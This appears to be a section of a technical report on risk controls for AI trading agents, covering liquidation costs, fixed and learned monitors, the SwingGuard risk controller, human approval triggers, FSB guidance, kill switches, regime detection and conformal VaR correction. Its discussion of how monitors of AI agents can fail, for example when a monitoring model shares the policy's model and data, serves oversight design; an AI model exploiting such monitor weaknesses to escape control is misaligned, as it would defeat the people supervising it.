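If $25m of these shares normally trades in a day, the 10% volume cap spreads the sale over ten days. Assuming new buyers return each morning at the market price, the fund avoids most of the $1.1m cost, but prices may fall while it waits. With daily volatility of 1%, the unsold shares add a standard deviation of about $0.4m to the fund's result, rising to about $1.3m if volatility is 3%, as it might be in a crisis. Selling slowly is clearly better in the calm market, but the choice is much closer in the crisis.

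The person responsible for the decision therefore needs an estimate of market depth as well as the drawdown. They may be able to sell the most liquid holdings first or, if the mandate allows it, sell index futures to reduce exposure quickly and then sell the shares more slowly, although the futures may not track the shares closely. Knight had to unwind about $3.5bn of long positions and $3.15bn of short positions, and it lost more than $460m, about 7% of their combined value.

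The order checks must also allow the fund to close its positions. AllPath caps the value of each order, but Zhang exempts orders that close an option position, arguing that a check that can trap the operator in a position "is itself a hazard". The exemption is incomplete because the daily cap on the number of trades still applies. On a busy day, the agent could use up its allowance and be unable to close an option that is losing money. A separate allowance for closing trades would solve this and still stop a program from repeating the same order endlessly.

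### Fixed rules and learned monitors

All the triggers on the example fund's ladder are fixed rules, so a risk manager can test each with invented data and predict exactly what the monitor will do. However, fixed rules respond only to the quantities someone chose to measure, and a threshold set in a calm market may be too high or too low in a volatile one.

A learned monitor can combine more information and vary its limits with market conditions. But it needs examples of dangerous markets, which are rare, and it may fail when a crisis differs from those in its training data. If the monitor trains on the same history as the policy, both may fail at the same time. The firm also has to validate the monitor as a statistical model, as it would its CVaR model.

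*A Risk Management Agent with Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Trading*, from the Spanish research centre CiTIUS, describes a risk agent that works separately from the program that chooses trades and is trained by reinforcement learning in its own environment. The agent leaves the trading decision unchanged and adjusts total exposure, the size of each position, and the prices at which to take a loss or a profit. Its inputs include indicators of the volatility regime and estimates of tail losses from quantile regression, which can estimate, for example, the loss that will be exceeded on 5% of days under current conditions. Quantile regression doesn't require returns to follow a normal distribution.

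The researchers tested the agent on shares, currencies and cryptocurrencies, and removed one component at a time. The tail-loss estimates contributed most to performance and robustness, while the regime indicators had a smaller, stabilising effect. Another layer combined the signals using fuzzy logic, which lets a condition such as "risk is high" be partly true. It helped most in extreme conditions, and in cryptocurrency markets it significantly reduced drawdowns and turnover.

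These results suggest that a risk agent should measure tail risk directly and not rely only on volatility. But an agent that sets position sizes is not an independent monitor, because it takes part in trading and its mistakes affect the fund's profit and loss just as the policy's do. Something outside both the agent and the policy still has to check the resulting portfolio against the mandate.

A firm can limit the damage from a learned monitor by letting it tighten limits but never loosen them:

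$$\text{cap in force}=\min(\text{fixed cap},\ \text{learned cap}).$$

If the learned cap is mistakenly 90%, the fund's fixed 60% equity cap still applies, but the fixed cap does not prevent an unnecessary sale if the learned cap is mistakenly 10%. The learned cap should therefore be able to block purchases automatically, but a person should approve any large sale it would require.

*SwingGuard* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules with a language model. It trades bitcoin and ether and can't sell short. Once a day, several language-model agents analyse the market, debate and propose a position. A separate risk controller runs every five minutes and puts the system into one of four states. The normal state allows the standard maximum position, the alert state lowers that maximum, and the survival state forces the system entirely into cash. The recovery state raises the maximum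 again in stages.

Fixed rules first screen market prices, news and blockchain data for anomalies. The controller consults the language model only if anomalies accumulate over six hours or a severe event occurs, and it falls back on a fixed rule if the model's answer is invalid. Waiting for anomalies to accumulate reduces false alarms. Over the six-month test, the controller made 52,992 checks for each currency, so a rule that was wrong once in 1,000 checks would have raised about 53 false alarms per currency. The controller is designed to leave the survival state slowly. A minimum time must have passed, and its checks on prices, volatility, new alarms and overall market recovery must all pass.

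The main experiment tested whether the agents should be given their risk limits before making a proposal. In one version, they received the current risk state and position cap in advance. In another, they proposed without this information, and the controller cut the proposal afterwards if necessary. Both versions used the same checks after the proposal. A third version removed the controller but kept the strategy's own stop-losses.

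| Version | Sharpe ratio | Total return | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits given before and enforced after the proposal | 2.98 | 37.2% | 6.4% |
| Limits only enforced after the proposal | 2.79 | 35.0% | 8.6% |
| No risk controller | 1.87 | 23.0% | 14.2% |

Su and colleagues argue that cutting a finished proposal can't reproduce the one the agents would have made if they had known the limits. A smaller maximum position might call for a different entry price and stop-loss. This is plausible, but the experiment is too short to confirm it. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. Even if the returns of the first two versions had a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.45, more than twice the measured gap of 0.19.

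The evidence for having a controller at all is somewhat better. Shrinking every position in the third version by about 40% would have reduced its drawdown to roughly 8.6%, but also its return to about 14%. The second version had the same drawdown and earned 35%, so the controller did more than make positions smaller. On 18 December 2024, for example, it closed a bitcoin position equal to 30% of the account before the price fell another 8.8%. But the tests covered only two currencies in a period when bitcoin rose by 58%, and Su and colleagues assumed a fixed trading cost. The tests don't show what would happen if the controller tried to sell everything in a thin market.

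The controller can stay independent even if the agents know their limits in advance, because information flows only one way and the agents can't change the risk state. A bigger concern is that the strategy agents and the controller's diagnosis both use GPT-4o, so misleading news could cause both to classify a dangerous market as safe. The fixed caps would still apply, but the controller might not switch to a lower cap.

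### Where a person is still needed

AllPath shows that fixed software checks can pass changes that a human operator would reject. During the first two and a half weeks of the study, the operator had to approve the changes that the agent's nightly review proposed to its trading rules. He rejected two of six, although both had passed every check. The agent proposed buying closer to the market price after a rise, but the operator expected semiconductor shares to fall back. For the next five weeks, changes took effect without his approval. The software checks rejected none of the 56 changes, and the operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, typically after about eight days. Removing a rule doesn't prove that it was harmful, and Zhang doesn't report the account's return.

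The operator's six approval decisions in the first period took a median of 8.8 hours, and one took more than three days because of a weekend. These delays are acceptable for a change in strategy but too long for an emergency, such as a flood of orders that must be cancelled. A firm should use human approval to decide what the policy may do and automatic controls to stop it when something goes wrong.

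The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, takes a similar approach in its final guidance on AI, published on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB strengthened its recommendations on AI agents after consulting on a draft in June. It recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, and that they oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

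The guidance's 12 practices also cover the board's responsibilities, data, testing and explainability. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that human oversight should depend on a system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that an agent's abilities can change over time, especially if it gains access to new tools. A frozen policy that outputs three portfolio weights doesn't have that problem, but it can still be hard to explain.

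The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), states that the board's decisions aren't binding and create no legal obligations, but the triggers are still worth adopting. The example fund could require approval for any order above $10m, or for a proposal that moves more than 10 percentage points of the portfolio in a day.

However, people can't review everything. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the June draft as a move towards automated monitoring for this reason. This makes the choice of monitor more important, because a second AI system with the same model and data as the first would formally add a check but might make the same mistakes.

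### Market-wide kill switches

In *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's Breeden (2026) worried that AI agents that respond the same way to the same event could increase volatility in a crisis. The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations that test which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden suggested that this work could also examine whether the whole market needs guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

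This was a question for research, not a proposal for a new rule, although Computer Weekly's headline said the Bank was exploring kill switches. The Bank was already under some pressure to act. In January, MPs had criticised its "wait-and-see approach" to AI, and the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) calls for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

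A market-wide switch would prevent funds from reducing their exposure and banks from adjusting their hedges. If a firm uses only its own switch, others can keep trading and may buy what it needs to sell. Stopping only AI traders would require regulators to identify them quickly, and could remove buyers just when other investors need them. A halt could still be worthwhile if it gave firms time to find a fault before their programs caused further losses.

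At the same conference, Adrian (2026) warned that kill switches and circuit breakers may work less well in private or fragmented markets, which lack some of an exchange's safeguards. For example, if trading in a share stops on one venue but continues privately elsewhere, a program could keep selling the share privately at worse prices. A firm's kill switch should therefore cover every broker and venue that its trading policy can reach. Its close-out plan should also allow for days when the fund can't sell at all, by setting aside enough cash to meet margin calls and client withdrawals until trading resumes.

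## Detecting a changed market and cutting risk

The triggers on the example fund's ladder respond mostly to losses and software faults. The market may have changed weeks before drawdown reaches 9%. A firm can look for earlier signs that the market no longer resembles the one in the policy's training data and reduce risk before the drawdown limit forces it to. But each sign takes time to become clear, and an alarm that reacts quickly will also go off when nothing has changed.

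### What to watch while the policy trades

The policy's inputs are the first data available, and the monitor can count how many fall outside the range that covered, say, 98% of the training data. It should also check how prices move together, because a change in correlation alone can push the fund over its VaR limit. Twenty days of returns are usually enough to tell a correlation of −0.4 from one of +0.6.

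Some market changes don't appear in a model's inputs. If low volatility used to precede gains and now precedes losses, the inputs still look normal. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) calls this the most dangerous kind of shift for a deployed model and notes that only outcomes can reveal it. In its air-quality data, prediction intervals began to miss the true values too often in the first weeks of use and continued to do so.

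The monitor therefore needs forecast errors too. A policy that outputs portfolio weights makes no forecast, but the critic that helped train it predicts future reward, so the firm can keep the critic running and log its errors. The firm can also log the errors of the volatility and CVaR models. A model's uncertainty about each forecast isn't a substitute for these errors. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), on models that rank shares, rejects that use in its title and cites evidence that prediction intervals can become badly unreliable as data change over time.

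The shield already logs the orders it corrects, so the rate of corrections is easy to collect. Suppose the shield normally corrects the policy on 5% of days and the rate rises to 20%. An alarm set at four corrections in 20 days would then go off in 59% of 20-day periods, compared with 1.6% at the normal rate. A steady rate is only weak evidence that the policy still works, because a policy can lose money while respecting every limit on its weights.

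Losses beyond VaR, or exceedances, test the risk model directly. They are rare by design, which makes them the slowest of the four signs.

### A hidden Markov model of regimes

Many systems combine such signs into a regime label using a *hidden Markov model*. This model assumes that the market is always in one of a few unobservable states, that each state has its own distribution of returns, and that the next state depends only on the current one.

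Here is an invented model with two states. Equities have a daily volatility of 1% in the calm state and 3% in the crisis state. A calm market has a 1% chance of turning into a crisis the next day, and a crisis has a 95% chance of continuing. Let *p*ₜ be the probability of a crisis after day *t*. The model first allows for an overnight switch, then compares how likely the day's return *r*ₜ was in each state:

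$$\hat p_t=0.95\,p_{t-1}+0.01\,(1-p_{t-1}),\qquad p_t=\frac{\hat p_t\,f_{\text{crisis}}(r_t)}{\hat p_t\,f_{\text{crisis}}(r_t)+(1-\hat p_t)\,f_{\text{calm}}(r_t)},$$

where *f* is the density of returns in each state. If the probability was 2% on Monday, the first step raises it to 2.9%. Equities then fall 2% on Tuesday. A fall of that size is about twice as likely in a crisis, so the second step raises the probability to 5.5%. If equities keep moving by 2% every day, the probability is 49% on the fifth day and 64% on the sixth. A single fall of 4%, on the other hand, would have taken it from 2% to 92% in one day. The model is quick to recognise a crash and slow to recognise a gradual rise in volatility, and one faulty price could make it report a crisis.

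After those six days, the model can revise its crisis probability for Tuesday from 5.5% to 49%, because the later returns suggest that the crisis had already begun. Such revised estimates, called smoothed probabilities, are useful for studying the past, but a backtest that uses them lets the policy sell on Tuesday with information from the following week. Only the original estimate, called the filtered probability, was available at the time. For the same reason, the firm has to estimate the volatilities and switching probabilities from earlier data.

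Yıldız and colleagues followed this rule. Their three-state model used eight features, including volatility, drawdown, the VIX and the correlation between equities and bonds, and they scaled these using statistics from the training period only. The model's states are unlabeled, so they called the one with the highest average VIX "crisis". Of the other two, they called the one with the higher equity return "bull" and the other "bear". Annual equity volatility in training was 9.4% in the bull state, 18.1% in the bear state and 44.4% in the crisis state. The states ranked in the same order on a US government index of financial stress.

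Their policy received the most likely label but not its probability, so it couldn't distinguish a 51% chance of a crisis from a 99% chance. A policy that receives the probabilities may still use them badly. *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* (Raj, 2025) trained a PPO policy with regime probabilities, and its largest drawdown was 72.6%, compared with 28.9% for equal weights. More elaborate networks did better (34.2% and 22.7%). The test was a stylised simulation built on annual returns, with only weak evidence that returns differed between regimes.

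### How long an alarm takes

Suppose the true daily chance of a loss larger than the 99% VaR rises from 1% to 5%, and nobody updates the VaR. Five such losses take an average of 100 trading days (5/0.05), or nearly five months. The chance of seeing all five within the first month is below 1%.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for banks, sets three zones for a bank's model based on its exceedances over 250 trading days: green for up to four, amber for five to nine, and red for ten or more. A day with missing data counts as an exceedance. The bank's capital requirement rises through the amber zone, and in the red zone the supervisor may ban the model. The bank must count exceedances using both its actual profit or loss and the profit or loss it would have made on the previous evening's positions, then use the higher count. The second count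 matters for a policy that trades during the day, because its trades could hide an error in the VaR.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates behind these zones. An accurate model has five or more exceedances in 10.8% of 250-day samples, while a model whose true exceedance rate is 5% has fewer than five in only 0.5%. Raising the threshold from five to ten almost eliminates false alarms, but the inaccurate model then goes undetected in 19.5% of samples. No single threshold keeps both errors low for every plausible inaccurate model, so the Committee uses zones.

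A volatility trigger can react faster than a count of exceedances because it uses the size of every day's move, while the count includes only the largest losses. If returns are normal and independent, a rise in the exceedance rate from 1% to 5% means their variance has doubled. The table compares alarms for detecting that change.

| Alarm | Average delay | False alarms if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
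| Five exceedances of 99% VaR, counting from zero | 100 days | In 10.8% of 250-day samples |
| Volatility over a week above 2 times normal | 66 days | One in 16 years |
| Volatility over 20 days above 1.25 times normal | 27 days | One in 18 months |
| Volatility over a week above 1.5 times normal | 15 days | 2.3 a year |

The volatility checks use separate weeks or 20-day periods. The count of exceedances usually starts above zero, so the Basel alarm often comes sooner than the table suggests. Real returns have fatter tails than a normal distribution, so volatility alarms would go off more often than this in an unchanged market. They can't replace the count of exceedances, which can expose a VaR that is wrong for a reason other than a change in volatility, such as a position missing from the risk model.

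Suppose the example fund responds to each false alarm by moving $25.3m, half its equities, into bonds for a month and then back. At 0.05% of the value traded, the four trades cost about $51,000. If equities earn 4 percentage points a year more than bonds, the fund also gives up about $81,000. With 2.3 false alarms a year, the total is roughly $300,000 a year, or 0.33% of the fund. That may be a fair price for detecting a change in 15 days instead of 100, but the client should know about the cost.

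### Adaptive conformal inference

A firm can use recent exceedances to adjust its VaR without waiting for an alarm. Conformal inference corrects any model's forecasts using its past errors. For VaR, a program subtracts each past forecast from the actual loss, takes a high quantile of the differences, and adds it to the next forecast. The standard method assumes that future errors will behave like past ones, which is not true when the market regime changes.

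Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed this assumption by letting the quantile move. Let ε be the target exceedance rate, εₜ the rate that the program uses on day *t*, and *e*ₜ equal 1 if the loss exceeded the VaR and 0 if it didn't. The program uses the 1 − εₜ quantile of past errors and then updates

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+\gamma(\varepsilon-e_t),$$

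where γ is the step size. An exceedance lowers εₜ, which raises the next VaR, and each day without one lets it drift back.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If εₜ falls below zero, the rule sets the VaR to infinity. No loss can exceed that, so εₜ has to rise again. It therefore never falls below −γ, and for the same reason at the other end it never rises above 1 + γ. Since the sum of all the updates must stay within this range,

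$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t-\varepsilon\right|\ \le\ \frac{\max(\varepsilon_1,\,1-\varepsilon_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

The exceedance rate thus approaches its target however the market behaves. With a target of 1% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the bound after one year is about ±80 percentage points, but nearly all of that width allows for too few exceedances. The same sum limits the total number of exceedances to ε*T* + (ε₁ + γ)/γ, or 5.5 in this case, so there can be at most five in a year.

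The drawback of this limit is that the VaR can become infinite. Three exceedances in quick succession take εₜ from 1% to −0.485%, and it recovers by only 0.005 percentage points a day. The VaR would stay infinite for 97 trading days, during which a fund with a VaR limit could hold no risky assets. A developer could cap the VaR at the largest past error, but the proof would no longer hold. Gibbs and Candès tested this step size with a 10% target, so a firm shouldn't assume it suits a 99% VaR.

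The guarantee also does not limit the loss on a particular day. The update comes after the loss, and a loss of $9m counts as one exceedance, the same as a loss one dollar over the VaR. A useless forecaster that announced an infinite VaR on 99 days and a VaR far too low on the hundredth could meet a 1% exceedance target exactly. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual ones because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

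### Tests on market returns

Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a target of 90% coverage. Their method stayed close to the target, including for Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis, when a version without updates failed. However, they measured coverage over two-year windows, and an average over that period can hide two weeks of very poor coverage.

Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, applied several corrections to VaR forecasts for the US stock market from January 2018 to December 2024 and looked at volatile periods separately. One forecast used the last 500 days of returns (historical simulation), and another used GARCH, which updated its volatility estimate every day. Without correction, losses exceeded the 99% VaR on 1.83% and 1.94% of days.

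Schmitt's own correction gives more weight to past errors that are recent and that occurred when volatility was similar to today's. If volatility jumps, errors from earlier volatile periods immediately count for more, so the correction can adjust before any exceedances occur.

| Forecast and correction | All days | Calmest fifth of days | Most volatile fifth | Average VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation, adaptive conformal | 1.48% | 1.71% | 2.29% | 4.57% |
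| Historical simulation, Schmitt's weighting | 0.63% | 1.42% | 0.86% | 5.21% |
| GARCH, adaptive conformal | 1.14% | 2.85% | 0.29% | 3.30% |
| GARCH, Schmitt's weighting | 0.63% | 1.42% | 0.57% | 3.81% |

With historical simulation, the adaptive method had more than twice the target rate of exceedances on the most volatile days, because it raised the VaR only after a run of exceedances. The weighted method did better on those days but produced a higher VaR, so a fund using it under a fixed VaR limit would have to hold positions about 12% smaller on average. The choice of forecaster made at least as much difference as the choice of method. With GARCH, the adaptive method had very few exceedances on volatile days and a much lower average VaR, but its exceedance rate on the calmest days rose to 2.85%, which a firm would have missed if it checked only crisis periods.

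Each fifth contains about 350 days, so 2.29% is eight exceedances and 0.86% is three. Schmitt repeated the test on 16 portfolios without retuning and found the same pattern for historical simulation at 99%. This supports the result, although all 16 portfolios cover the same seven years. His weighting also lacks the long-run guarantee, and none of the corrections applied to historical simulation stopped exceedances on the index from clustering.

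*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) tries to make the adaptive method itself adjust faster. In tests on synthetic data, its method stayed close to its target after an abrupt change, while the methods it was compared with struggled.

### Matching the response to the alarm

An alarm that often goes off by mistake should lead to a response that costs little. The cheapest response is to reduce positions in proportion to volatility. If 20-day volatility is 1.25 times normal, the fund multiplies its equity weight by 1/1.25, cutting it from 55% to 44%. A false alarm then moves 11% of the fund instead of the 27.5% in the earlier example, and the fund returns to its usual weight as the volatility estimate falls.

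Abstention means ignoring the policy's current proposal and holding a portfolio that doesn't depend on it. It suits cases where the policy's recent forecasts have stopped working but the market is calm. If the problem persists, the firm can switch to a fallback rule, such as fixed weights or the rule-following allocator that had no breaches in Yıldız and colleagues' test. The fallback should not use the policy's data feed or regime label, and the firm has to test and approve it in advance. The fund must also be able to move from its present holdings to the fallback portfolio within a few days. A full stop is for cases where nobody can explain what the policy is doing.

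### Signals whose direction reverses

The longest test of abstention for portfolios involves a signal that keeps its strength but changes direction, which volatility alarms can't detect. In *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions*, MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli (2026) built a stock-return predictor on 24 US shares and decided in advance to trade against its forecasts on 82 others. From 2017 to 2025 this earned 13.88% a year, compared with 14.38% for equal weights. Following the forecasts earned 14.04%, also less than equal weights, with gains in part of the period that were later lost.

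They then designed a controller that chooses each day among three portfolios. Safe is a low-turnover portfolio that ignores the forecasts. Follow starts from Safe and shifts some weight with the forecasts, while Reverse starts from Safe and shifts some weight against them. The controller tracks what all three would have earned over five days and gradually moves towards those that did well.

Before the system trades, a gate checks the last 50 completed results for Follow and for Reverse. It permits a direction only if that direction's average gain over Safe is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero, and otherwise puts the money in Safe. A separate loss budget reserves the worst possible loss on every open position, so that their combined losses can't exceed what the account can bear. Only 20% of the capital can be traded this way, and the rest always stays in Safe.

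The controller abstained completely on 62% of decisions, and the account never fell more than 0.159% behind Safe. The bets were tiny, however. With 20% of the capital, shifts of at most 10% and an average of 10.8% of the decision given to Follow or Reverse, the average shift was about 0.2% of the account. The gate didn't reduce the worst shortfall, which was 0.106% without the gate and 0.268% without both the gate and the budget. In simulated markets, the gate responded appropriately to signal quality, abstaining on 98% of decisions when the signal was worthless and on about a third when it was useful.

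MohammadpourAzari and colleagues specify that "safe" means close to the Safe portfolio. That portfolio had a largest drawdown of 37.3% when they ran it on its own, so abstaining would not have kept the example fund within its 10% limit. They designed the controller after seeing the failed test, and the 82 shares covered the same years as the original 24, so the study doesn't show how the controller would handle a new regime.

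### Limits that change with the regime

A regime label becomes more dangerous when the mandate depends on it. Suppose the example fund adopts Yıldız and colleagues' equity limits (at least 40% in a bull market, at most 30% in a crisis) and holds 55% in equities when the label changes to crisis. It must then sell $23m of equities. If the volume cap allows sales of $1.5m a day, this takes 16 trading days, or 31 if market volume halves in the crisis. Other funds with similar models may be selling at the same time.

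The crisis may be over by then. The test by Yıldız and colleagues contained 97 crisis days. Judging by the number of days they count as just after a switch, these fell into about six spells, with an average length of about 16 days. The fund would finish selling just as the label switched back, and would then have to buy again. Even the smallest compliant switch, from 40% to 30% and back, would cost the example fund $184,000 in equity trades alone if each trade moved prices against it by 1%.

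A wrong label can also prevent the fund from cutting risk. If the model is slow to label a crisis, the bull-market rules still apply, and a manager who sees the danger and cuts equities to 20% breaches the 40% floor. The example fund's ladder would also breach it, because selling half the equities takes their weight from 55% to about 27.5%. The mandate should therefore make the floor a soft limit that lapses whenever the risk function orders a reduction.

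Firms can also avoid the sudden switch by making the limits depend on the probability of a crisis. With *p* as that probability, the equity cap would be

$$\text{cap}=(1-p)\times 80\%+p\times 30\% .$$

In the two-state example, the cap is 77% after the first fall of 2% and 55% after the fifth, so the fund can start selling before the label changes. A rise in the crisis probability from 49% to 51% no longer forces a large trade. A single 4% fall would still lower the cap to 34% overnight, so the mandate also needs a cure period long enough to complete the sale. If the firm keeps separate labels, it can switch to the crisis label only when the crisis probability is high and switch back only when it is low. This reduces switching back and forth but makes the fund slower to buy again.

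### Retraining and earlier approval

Retraining is the slowest response because the new regime has to produce data first. MohammadpourAzari and colleagues retrained their original predictor every 126 trading days and held back the latest 126 days to calibrate it. If the market changes the day after a retraining, the next version is fitted entirely to data from the old regime, and the one after that arrives a year after the change. Retraining as soon as an alarm goes off avoids this delay but leaves the policy with perhaps 15 days of relevant data. Weighting those days heavily could keep the policy tuned to a crisis after the crisis has ended.

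If the head of risk approved one version of the policy, as in the example fund, the approval doesn't cover a retrained network, even if its code and reward are unchanged. The firm could instead approve a retraining procedure in advance, with fixed data rules and tests that every new version must pass before it trades.

Those tests can reuse the decision log. The risk function feeds the saved inputs to both versions and compares the proposed weights. The new version needs a full review if the weights differ by more than 5 percentage points on more than one decision in 20, or if it does worse in a replay of past crises. Otherwise it can run alongside the old version for a few weeks without sending orders. If the old version is no longer fit to trade, the fallback rule trades in the meantime.

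Continuous learning doesn't fit this arrangement, because each version would be out of date before anyone finished testing it. Adaptive conformal inference also updates every day, but it changes only one number, by a known rule and within a known range. The risk team can therefore test the rule on any sequence of losses and approve it, rather than approving each update. No comparable test exists for a network with thousands of parameters that change after every trade.

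The Basel banking standards require a one-year backtesting report before a supervisor approves a risk model, though they don't cover trading policies. If a trading desk loses permission to use its model because it failed a check on the model's daily profits and losses, it needs an acceptable exceedance record over the past 12 months to regain permission. A firm that required a 12-month record from every version of a policy, but retrained every 126 days, would replace each version before it could be approved.
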